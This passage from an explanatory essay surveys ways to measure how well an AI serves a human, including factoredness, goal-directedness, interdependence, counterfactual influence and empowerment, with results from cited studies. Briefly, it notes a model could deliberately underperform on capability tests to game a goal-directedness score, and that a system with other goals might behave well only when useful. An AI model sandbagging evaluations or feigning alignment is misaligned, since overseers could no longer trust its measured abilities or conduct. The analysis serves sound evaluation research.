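To measure how well the AI serves the human, we can use the AI's payoff as g and the human's as G. In the sum-and-difference game, changing y moves both payoffs in the same direction, so the AI's factoredness towards the human is 1. Changing x moves them in opposite directions, so the human's factoredness towards the AI is 0. These values differ only because we vary a different agent's action in each case, since swapping g and G doesn't change the product. If we instead compared every pair of cells in the payoff table, two pairs would agree, two would disagree and two would be ties, whichever agent we were measuring.

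Without ties, factoredness averaged over all the agent's options is (1 + tau)/2, so it contains the same information as tau. But we can also calculate it only at the option the AI picks. If the AI picks option a from the four above, factoredness is 2/3 if the human prefers b and 1 if the human also prefers a. Factoredness still doesn't measure how much the human loses.

Agogino and Tumer tested several rewards on 30 simulated rovers, which had 15 steps to observe points of interest on a plane. An observation was worth less from further away, and the system's reward counted only the closest rover to each point. Each rover used a small neural network to turn its sensor readings into movements, and the simulation added 10% noise to these. The researchers compared four rewards:

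- the system's total reward;
- a selfish reward, equal to what the rover's observations would be worth if it were alone;
- a difference reward, equal to the system's reward minus what it would be without this rover;
- a version of the difference reward that took account only of other rovers within 10 units.

Suppose a rover can either join another rover already beside a point worth 10 or go to an unobserved point worth 3. If we ignore distant observations, the rewards are as follows.

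| Reward | Join the other rover | Go to the unobserved point |
|---|---|---|
| System's total | 10 | 13 |
| Selfish | 10 | 3 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 |

The selfish reward encourages the rover to duplicate work. Whenever this rover changes its action, the difference reward changes by the same amount as the system's reward, because the subtracted part doesn't depend on what this rover does. The difference reward and the system's reward are therefore both fully factored.

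In one environment, the points stayed in the same places. Rovers with the selfish reward learned quickly but achieved only mediocre results, partly because the reward discouraged them from crossing between two areas with points. Rovers with the system's reward learned slowly but eventually overtook them. The difference reward did very well, and the limited version did even better, although it was not fully factored and covered less than 3% of the area at any time.

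In a harder environment, 100 points appeared in new random places each time. Rovers with the full difference reward did best, and those with the limited version also did well. Rovers with the system's reward did poorly. Those with the selfish reward did worse still, and their results declined as they learned.

The last result is the most relevant to AI. When an agent's payoff often conflicts with someone else's, making the agent better at pursuing its payoff can make things worse for them. But perfect agreement between payoffs didn't guarantee good results, because a rover with the system's reward had trouble telling its own effect from that of 29 others. Wolpert and Lawson likewise found that, in simulations of 50 agents, some rewards that were easier to learn from but not factored consistently did better than factored ones.

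### Inferring a ranking from behaviour

The rovers' designers knew all the rewards because they had chosen them. We usually have to infer an AI's ranking from its choices, which works only if the AI is competent. If an assistant buys apples when the shop also has oranges, it may rank apples higher, or it may not have found the oranges.

Even knowing that an AI is competent isn't enough to predict how it will rank options in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. We know that it wants the best average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Depending on its beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease, the AI could expect the second treatment to be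 anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first. All these beliefs are consistent with everything we've observed, so we can't tell which treatment it will rank first.

An alternative is to start with a goal and ask how well it explains the AI's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version of this maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For each average payoff the agent could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × expected payoff). The number β describes how strongly the agent pursues the goal. It is 0 for random choices, very large for an agent that almost always picks the best option, and negative for one that tends to pick bad ones. They choose the β that best fits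 the agent's behaviour, and then calculate

goal-directedness = average of ln(predicted probability of the actual choice) − ln(1/number of options)

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

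### When the goal is the human's

We can turn this into a measure of service by using the human's payoff as the goal. We then don't need to know the AI's own payoffs or ranking, but we do need to define the human's payoff by what happens to the human, independently of what the AI tends to do. MacDermott and colleagues note that any agent that always acts the same way looks perfectly directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative.

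The basic score has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helping the human from harming them. In the sum-and-difference game, an AI that always picks y=2 scores 0.69 towards the human's payoff. With the roles swapped, an AI that always picks x=2 also scores 0.69, although it is doing the worst it can for the human. Measuring service therefore requires the correction that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, which makes the score negative if the agent does worse than random choice. The two AIs then score 0.69 and −0.69.

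With two options, the signed score, like Kosoy's coefficient, depends only on how often the AI picks the better one. With more options, it also depends on how much they differ in value to the human, unlike tau. When the AI picks a from the four options above, and a is worth 10 to the human and b is worth 100, the score is −0.14. It is negative because a random choice would give the human 28.75 on average, which is more than 10. The score rises to 0.66 if a is worth 99, and to ln 4, or 1.39, if a is the human's favourite. Rescaling the human's payoffs doesn't change any of these scores.

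But the score measures evidence that the AI is pursuing a goal, not how much it helps. If three of four options are equally good for the human and the fourth is bad, an AI that always picks a good one helps as much as it can but scores only ln(4/3), or about 0.29, because random choices would also be good three times out of four.

MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, the score of the best possible behaviour fell. An assistant will therefore tend to score low if the person it serves has goals that are easy to satisfy.

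If the AI's choice doesn't affect the human at all, the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that when there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and one wandering at random look the same. A score of 0 there doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. For a measure of service, 0 is reasonable when the choice doesn't affect the human, but we should report such cases separately from those where an AI chose at random between options that did affect the human.

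They also point out that it is hard to say exactly which goal an agent has. An agent that wants to win a tennis match may behave just like one that wants to win it in under an hour. Similarly, an AI that serves a human's goal only because it happens to coincide with its own may behave just like one that has the human's goal. In the original sum-and-difference game, the AI cares only about y−x, yet it gets the highest possible score towards x+y. To tell the two goals apart, we would have to test the AI in a game where they conflict, such as one where the human's payoff is x−y.

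Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about interaction is harder to answer, because the method treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. We can avoid this by holding the human's strategy fixed, but the score then applies only while the human keeps behaving the same way.

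### Separating willingness from ability

A clumsy assistant that does its best will get a low score on any of these behavioural measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

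This formula has the same form as Kosoy's coefficient, but its scale runs from random choice to the best the agent can do. Because the goal comes from the prompt, the formula can measure how fully a model uses its abilities for the user.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm, the model scores 0.5 because its towers are halfway between the other two averages.

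They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task, and most didn't use their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly general about each model. These models are now old, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current ones.

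The method also relies on the model trying hard in the simple tests. A model that deliberately did badly in them would seem less capable than it is, and could then get a high score for a mediocre effort on the real task. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is indifferent to the user, since developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. In the tests, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on grids of various sizes. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, as expected if ability was the limit. Some grids also contained a useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs on these grids, but it picked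 up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A test that recorded only whether the model reached the goal would not have detected this.

Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with different goals could still behave well when that is useful to it, so they also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They reconstructed a rough map of the grid from these activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that look like a lack of interest in the goal may therefore come from the model having the goal's location wrong.

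## Weighting choices by how much they affect the other agent

An AI can rank its options exactly as the human does and still make almost no difference to the human. Suppose we change the human's payoff in the sum-and-difference game from x+y to x+ky, where k is a positive constant, and leave the AI's payoff at y−x. The AI and the human both still prefer y=2, so the AI's rank agreement and factoredness towards the human are both 1. But the choice is worth k to the human, which could be very large or close to zero.

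We can express the AI's influence as its share of the variance in the human's payoff, weighting all four outcomes equally. The human's choice contributes 1/4 to the variance and the AI's contributes k²/4, so the AI's share is k²/(1+k²).

| k | Rank agreement of the AI towards the human | AI's share of the variance | Payoff correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
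| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| −10 | −1 | 0.99 | −0.77 |

The correlation is negative at k=0.1 even though the AI's preferred choice helps the human. This is because the correlation also counts the human's choice, which hurts the AI and accounts for nearly all the variation in the human's payoff when k is small. In the last two rows, the AI has the same influence but uses it in opposite directions. We therefore can't work out either agreement or influence from the other.

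### Actor, partner and joint control

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory, a more general way to separate the two agents' effects. It splits each person's payoffs into three parts. Suppose John and Mary each decide whether to share food. John's payoff is listed first.

| | Mary shares | Mary doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| **John shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
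| **John doesn't share** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma from earlier with 1 added to every payoff. John's payoffs split as follows:

- Actor control is the average effect of John's own choice. He gets 2 on average if he shares and 3 if he doesn't, a difference of 1.
- Partner control is the average effect of Mary's choice. John gets 3.5 on average if she shares and 1.5 if she doesn't, a difference of 2.
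- Joint control is the part that depends on the combination of choices. John gets 2.5 on average when they do the same thing and 2.5 when they do different things, a difference of 0.

The word "control" doesn't imply that anyone is exercising it deliberately. Kelley and Thibaut then define how far John's payoff depends on Mary:

degree of interdependence = (partner² + joint²) / (actor² + partner² + joint²)

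For John this is 4/5, so Mary's choice accounts for 80% of the variance in his payoff. In the modified sum-and-difference game, the human's actor control is 1, partner control is k and joint control is 0, so the formula gives k²/(1+k²), as before.

A second formula measures how well the two people's interests correspond. Here A, P and J are actor, partner and joint control, with their signs, and the small letters stand for John and Mary:

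correspondence = 2 × (Aⱼ × Pₘ + Aₘ × Pⱼ + Jⱼ × Jₘ) / (sum of the squares of all six numbers)

Sharing lowers one's own payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 2, so the correspondence is 2 × (−2 − 2)/10 = −0.8. In games where each player has two options, correspondence equals 1 − 2 × the competitiveness index of Demuynck and colleagues. Both measures are symmetric. The product Aⱼ × Pₘ describes what John's choice does to both people, and Aₘ × Pⱼ describes what Mary's does, but the direction is lost when the formula adds them. In the original sum-and-difference game, the human's product is −1 and the AI's is +1, so they add to 0.

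Asymmetric dependence is John's degree of interdependence minus Mary's. A positive value means that Mary has more power over John than he has over her. The score changes if the two agents are swapped, but it measures power rather than how much one agent's choices serve the other's goals. In the sum-and-difference game, the human's asymmetric dependence on the AI is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 both when k=10 and when k=−10, even though the AI's preferred choice lowers the human's payoff by 10 when k=−10.

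People seem to distinguish power from conflict without any training in game theory. *How Do People Think About Interdependence?* (Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) started with 242 statements about social situations and found that people could reliably tell apart five dimensions, including mutual dependence, power and conflict. They couldn't reliably identify coordination, where joint control matters. Users could therefore probably tell us whether an AI has power over them and whether its goals match theirs, but they may be worse at judging how its effect depends on their own response.

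### Keeping the sign of partner control

Squaring partner control removes its sign, so someone who always shares and someone who never does look equally influential. We can keep the sign to get a directed measure of service. We take the human's average payoff when the AI takes its actual action and subtract the average when it takes the alternative. In the sum-and-difference game, the result is +1 for the AI's effect on the human and −1 for the human's effect on the AI. It is +2 for a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, −2 for one who defects, and −10 for the AI that steals.

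Razin and Feigh (2021) keep the sign in a similar way in *Committing to interdependence*, a study of trust between humans and robots. In their example, a person decides whether to trust a self-driving car or drive manually. The person's payoffs include feelings such as regret.

| | Car works | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person trusts the car** | 50 | −100 |
| **Person drives manually** | −50 | 30 |

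The −50 is for someone who has an accident while driving manually and wishes they had trusted the car. The 30 is for someone who is pleased to learn they were right not to trust it. On average, the person gets 0 if the car works and −35 if it fails, so the car's signed partner control is +35 when it works. Joint control is much larger, at 115, because the effect of the car's reliability depends heavily on whether the person uses it.

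If the person trusts the car with probability p, the effect of the car working is

35 + (2p − 1) × 115

This is 150 if the person always trusts the car and −80 if they never do. Partner control alone corresponds to p = 1/2. If the person can find out whether the car works before deciding, they will trust a working car and get 50, or drive a broken one manually and get 30, so they gain only 20 from having a working car. Anyone measuring service has to specify which of these situations they are describing.

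We also need to be careful about what goes into the payoffs. The −80 comes from an accident that the working car didn't cause and from how the person feels about their own decision, so it would be odd to count it against the car.

Averaging equally over the human's choices can even give the wrong sign. In the earlier T/B game where the AI helps, picking L has a signed partner control of −0.5, because L is worse for the human in the bottom row. But the human never picks that row, and in the top row L raises the human's payoff by 1. When we know how the human behaves, we should use that behavior instead of weighting their choices equally.

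To compare different people, Razin and Feigh divide payoffs by the most extreme one, which turns 35 into 0.35. The result depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change the person's preferences, but it lowers the result to 0.23. Dividing by √(actor² + partner² + joint²) instead gives 0.29 in both cases. In the modified sum-and-difference game, the same calculation gives k/√(1+k²), which is the correlation between the AI's choice and the human's payoff.

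### Learnability

Besides factoredness, Agogino and Tumer calculated a ratio they call learnability, which compares an agent's influence on a reward with everyone else's:

learnability = (change in the reward when only this agent's action changes) / (change in the reward when only the other agents' actions change)

They average this over many alternative situations. With the human's payoff as the reward and the AI as the agent, learnability in the modified sum-and-difference game is exactly k.

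High learnability meant that a rover could easily see how its own actions affected its reward. The selfish reward didn't depend on the other rovers, so the denominator was 0 and the learnability was infinite. The system's reward had low learnability. Agogino and Tumer note that rewards with high factoredness generally have low learnability, and vice versa. The difference reward is a partial exception, because the subtraction removes some of the other rovers' effects.

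They had the rovers act at random, calculated both numbers for the situations that came up, and plotted each number on its own map instead of combining the two into one. The maps showed, for example, that the system's reward was reasonably learnable near points of interest but not elsewhere. In the harder environment, choosing a reward this way was about 100 times faster than running the full simulations.

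Learnability has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the AI is helping. It can also be large when little is at stake. If the human's payoff is y/1000 and the human's own choice has no effect on it, the AI's learnability is infinite, even though the AI can add at most 0.001 to that payoff.

### An influence-weighted average

To score an AI over many situations, we can weight each choice by its range, which is the difference between the best and the worst the AI could have done for the human:

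influence-weighted score = sum of (range × score) / sum of ranges

Suppose an AI serves the human in 99 choices with a range of 1 and opposes the human in one choice with a range of 1,000. If we score each choice with Kosoy's coefficient, the ordinary average is 0.99 and the average weighted by range is 99/1,099, or about 0.09. If we instead use rank agreement, which runs from −1 to 1, the averages are 0.98 and about −0.82.

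With Kosoy's coefficient, the range cancels the denominator for each choice. The weighted average is then the total amount by which the human did better than the worst possible result, divided by the largest amount possible. Turner and Kosoy disagreed about how to score choices that have no effect on the human, and another participant in the 2021 discussion wanted to score them as 0. Their score doesn't change the weighted average, because these choices have a weight of 0.

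This average is a new measure of service, but researchers already use the same kind of weight for other purposes. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions leading to an action, to imitate an AI that already performs well (the expert). According to *MAVIPER* (2022), VIPER weights each situation by the expert's expected payoff minus the payoff from the worst action. If the expert plays perfectly, this difference is the range of expected payoffs across the available actions. The weights concentrate the training on situations where a mistake could greatly reduce the payoff.

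Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) show in *dtControl 2+ε* that many of a controller's decisions can be nearly irrelevant. Their tool simplifies a decision tree as far as possible while keeping its performance within a chosen distance of the best. In one example, a robot has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting obstacles. An exact tree for its behaviour has 33 nodes, but a tree with five nodes lowers its chance of success by at most 0.001. When they allowed a loss of 0.01, nearly half of their test problems needed only one node, which means the controller can try the same action everywhere. An unweighted comparison with the original controller could therefore count many disagreements that hardly matter. Some hardly matter because the system rarely reaches those situations, so we should also weight each choice by how often it comes up.

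### Problems with the weights

Like Kosoy's coefficient, the range depends on the worst option. When the options are worth 0, 1 and 10 to the human, adding one worth −90 raises the range from 10 to 100. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes an alternative by Huang and colleagues, the value of the best option minus the average value. In this example, it rises less, from 6.3 to 29.8, but an option that nobody would choose still makes the decision look more important.

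A large range doesn't mean that a decision is difficult, either. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculated ranges for a small version of Pac-Man. When the aim was to eat, the most important positions were those right beside the food, where the player presumably needs no guidance. An AI could get a high weighted score by avoiding obvious disasters, even if it did badly at everything else.

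The ranges also have to be on the same scale across situations. Multiplying all of a human's payoffs by 10 leaves the weighted average unchanged, but rescaling the payoffs in only one situation can change it. If we ask someone to rate the result of every task from 1 to 10, choosing a font and choosing a surgeon could both have a range of 9 and so get the same weight. To average over several people, we would have to decide how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another.

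Even for one person, the result can depend on a single estimate. In the example with 100 choices, if the largest range were 100 instead of 1,000, the weighted score would be 0.50, and if it were 10,000, the score would be 0.01. Random testing makes this worse. Suppose one choice in 100 is high-stakes and we test the AI on 50 random choices. About 60% of the time, the test will include no high-stakes choices and the score will be 1. If it includes one, the score will be about 0.05. A better method is to look for high-stakes choices deliberately, test them separately, and weight the results by how common such choices are.

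Another problem is that the weighted score counts influence an AI has but doesn't use. Suppose an assistant has access to its user's bank account. Every day for 100 days, it could steal $10,000 but doesn't, and it also misses a chance to save the user $10. Its weighted score is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 0.999, although the user has gained nothing from having the assistant. Comparing against a baseline of no assistant gives a more sensible result: the user gained $0 out of a possible $1,000. The unused power still matters, since it determines how much the user could lose if the assistant's behaviour changed, but we should report it separately.

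Measuring influence only from what an AI has done leads to the opposite mistake. If the AI always picks y=2, its choice always adds k to the human's payoff, but because y never varies, the AI accounts for none of the observed variance in that payoff. A perfectly reliable helper would therefore seem to have no influence. We can avoid this only by asking what would have happened if the AI had chosen differently.

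### Counterfactual influence

Researchers who train several AI agents together have tried to measure this kind of influence for years. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for changing what other agents do. They compare how likely each of B's actions is, given what A did, with how likely it would be on average over the actions A might have taken:

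influence of A on B = sum over B's actions of P(action | A's choice) × log[P(action | A's choice) / P(action)]

Suppose an assistant recommends each of two restaurants half the time, and its user goes to the recommended one with probability 0.9. Without knowing the recommendation, we would expect the user to go to each restaurant half the time. The influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, which occurs when the user always follows the recommendation.

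The formula gives 0.53 bits whether the assistant recommends the better restaurant or the worse one. It gives 0 if the assistant always recommends the same restaurant, however closely the user follows its advice, because it averages over what the assistant is likely to do.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two simulated games where agents collect apples and can do better as a group by cooperating. Groups trained with the reward earned more in total than groups trained without it. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Other agents could then tell from its movements that an apple was outside their field of view.

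They acknowledge that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways, but argue that this isn't a problem when the influence comes through messages, because the listener can ignore them and learns to respond only if doing so increases its own reward. This argument is reasonable for an agent that gets thousands of chances to learn which messages are useful, but much weaker for a person who gets one confident but wrong answer and can't check it.

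Later methods also test whether the influence is useful. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to estimate how much teammates' futures would have changed over several steps if one agent had acted differently. It looks several steps ahead because some help is delayed. For example, an agent chasing prey might move out of a teammate's way, which does nothing immediately but lets the teammate reach a better position later. *MAGIC* then multiplies the size of the effect by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team's prospects have improved. It beat earlier methods by an average of 26.9% on one group of tasks and 10.1% on another.

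This combines the size of an agent's influence with a direction, but it doesn't measure how well one agent serves another. The multiplier is the same for every agent on the team. If one agent's action leaves the team 2 worse off and another's leaves it 5 better off, the team gains 3 overall and both agents get credit for their influence. The multiplier also can't be negative, so a harmful action can lose its bonus but never receives a penalty.

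An AI's effect on a person often depends on what the person does next, such as how they respond to an email it sends. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar delayed effect in simulated battles, where a team directly controls its own members' positions, which then affect how the opponents move and attack. Kim and colleagues estimate how strongly each feature that the team controls affects the opponents' later response. Because some of these responses don't affect who wins, they also calculate how much each feature affects the team's expected reward. This second number is an absolute value, so it shows how much a feature matters but not whether a particular change to it was good.

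Another approach is to measure the change in payoff directly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for language models that work together. In one arrangement, a "Thinker" writes reasoning and a "Solver" uses it to answer a question. The Thinker's credit is calculated like the rovers' difference reward, as the reward the two get together minus the reward the Solver gets alone. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the credit is 1 when the Thinker's reasoning turns a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 when it makes no difference, and −1 when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

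If we put a human in the Solver's place and use the human's payoff as the reward, this becomes the gain over having no AI. It already includes the size and direction of the effect, so it needs no separate weight. We can have a language model answer the same question with and without the Thinker's reasoning, but with a person, as with the patients in the treatment example, we can observe only one of the two results.

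## Measuring how many of a human's possible goals an AI keeps within reach

We can credit an assistant for changing a person's payoff only if we know that payoff. Measuring rank agreement requires only the person's ranking of the options. Often nobody knows either, because the assistant is new to the person or the person hasn't decided what they want. We can instead score the assistant by what the person can still bring about, whatever they turn out to want.

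In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this, which they named empowerment. It is the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into a later state of the world:

empowerment = the largest possible value of [H(later state) − H(later state | actions)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which equals log₂ k when there are k equally likely possibilities. H(later state | actions) is the uncertainty about the later state that remains once we know what the person did. Subtracting it from H(later state) gives the mutual information between the actions and the later state. The largest value of this mutual information, over all the ways the person could choose their actions, is called the channel capacity in communication theory. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of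 different states the person can choose between.

Suppose a locked door cuts a person off from two of a building's four rooms. An AI can leave the door locked, open it, or carry the person to the room they want.

| What the AI does | Rooms the person can choose between | Empowerment | Does the person get to the room they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door locked | 2 | 1 bit | Only if it is one of those two |
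| Opens the door | 4 | 2 bits | Yes, if they walk there |
| Carries the person there, whatever they do | None | 0 bits | Yes |

Carrying the person gives a Kosoy coefficient of 1, because they end up where they wanted to be, but leaves them with an empowerment of 0, because nothing they do makes any difference. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same choice for a robot that meets a person in a hallway blocked by heavy objects. The robot could clear a path or carry the person through, and according to the paper, either may be appropriate, depending on the context.

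In another of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot doesn't increase a person's empowerment by opening a door that is too small for them or that leads somewhere they can already reach. Unreliable outcomes also add less to empowerment, as in the restaurant example. If a person choosing between two rooms ends up in the wrong one a tenth of the time, their empowerment is again about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead we look, since someone who needs ten steps to reach the far rooms can't choose them within five.

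### The direction of control

Empowerment can also measure how much one agent's actions can influence another agent's state. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani combined three quantities for a robot that works with a human: the human's empowerment, the human's empowerment over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. These correspond loosely to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself. A human has 1 bit of empowerment over a robot that stops or goes on command, and none over a robot that keeps going whatever the human says.

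According to Du and colleagues, earlier work on companions in computer games had instead used the companion's empowerment over the player. A companion that pushes the player around would score high on this measure, even though the player may have no control over the companion.

Empowerment is directed, but it doesn't measure how much a choice benefits someone. In the sum-and-difference game, the human's payoff is 2 or 3 if the AI picks y=1, and 3 or 4 if it picks y=2. The human has 1 bit of control over the payoff in both cases, so the score is the same even though y=2 helps the human more. If the AI could wait to see x and then pick y=3−x, the payoff would always be 3 and the human would have 0 bits of control.

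### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity is hard to compute because it requires a search over every way the person could act. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, and calls it effective empowerment. It measures how much the person's current action reveals about a state a random number of steps ahead, then adds up the results over time, giving later ones less weight.

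The two versions can differ a lot. Suppose all four rooms are open, and a person goes to the kitchen 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. Their channel capacity is 2 bits, but their effective empowerment for this one choice is about 1.36 bits. If they always go to the kitchen, their effective empowerment is 0.

Effective empowerment therefore has the advantage that it doesn't rise when an assistant opens a door the person would never use. But the score is also zero for someone who knows exactly what they want. An assistant could raise the score to 2 bits by making the person so indecisive that they pick a room at random.

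### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues tested empowerment in a simulated grid where heavy blocks had trapped a human. A robot could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the human wanted to reach. They estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. They compared this robot with others that inferred the goal from the human's movements, using 100 random goals in each situation. They counted steps only in successful trials.

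| Robot | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it from all squares | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

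A robot that inferred the goal sometimes put a block on top of it by mistake. The human then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither did anything useful before time ran out. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block, but it was slower because it opened up paths without knowing which one the human needed.

Du and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but wasn't given the site's location. Because the lander's position is continuous, they didn't count distinct states. Instead, they gave one version of the copilot a bonus for the variance of the lander's final positions in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one without the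 bonus. They also agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They rated their control of the lander higher too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

Variance is only a rough substitute for empowerment. The positions of two rooms at opposite ends of a 100-metre corridor have a variance of 2,500, while those of four rooms spaced a metre apart have a variance of 1.25, although the four rooms give a person more choices. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. A lander in the air can still go almost anywhere.

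### A guarantee about rewards

Myers and colleagues asked when raising someone's empowerment also helps them get what they want. They prove that if the future counts for enough,

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.718 and β describes how strongly the human favours better options. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed average reward, if β stays the same.

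The proof assumes that the human's choices follow the exponential rule used in the measure of goal-directedness, that the human and the AI can together reach every state, and that the rewards the human might care about are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is the least realistic, since most people want to be in the kitchen more often than in the boiler room. The theorem is about an average over all these possible rewards, so it doesn't guarantee anything to a particular person with a particular goal. It gives only a lower limit on that average, so raising empowerment might not raise the average itself.

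Myers and colleagues estimated effective empowerment in larger environments by training neural networks to predict future states with and without the human's current action as input. They tested the method in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare meals together. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
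|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one case, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. By following the human's lead, the assistant made the human's action matter more. But the "human" was a program trained to imitate human players, and Myers and colleagues didn't test the assistant with real people.

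### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

A coding assistant often writes a long block of code that is mostly right but depends on one wrong guess about what the programmer wants. To prevent this, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces Empower, a method that trains assistants to write only the predictable part and then stop.

To train the assistant, researchers cut off a finished program at a random point and have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose token probabilities, multiplied together, stay above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first four multiply to 0.83, and including the fifth lowers the product to 0.41, so the assistant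 learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

Predictable text carries little information about the rest of the program, so the programmer loses little control, and therefore little empowerment, by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text isn't always important. A programmer might be equally likely to choose either of two names for a variable, and the choice makes no difference to what the program does, even if the name appears throughout it.

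Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. They report that it raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline, but their detailed results don't support 192% as an average. The table compares Empower with assistants trained to write the next 20 tokens, and with the best alternative listed for each pairing.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Success with Empower | Success with 20-token training | Gain over 20-token training | Gain over best alternative |
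|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 107% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 151% | 151% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 93% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 31% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 191% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 72% | 43% |

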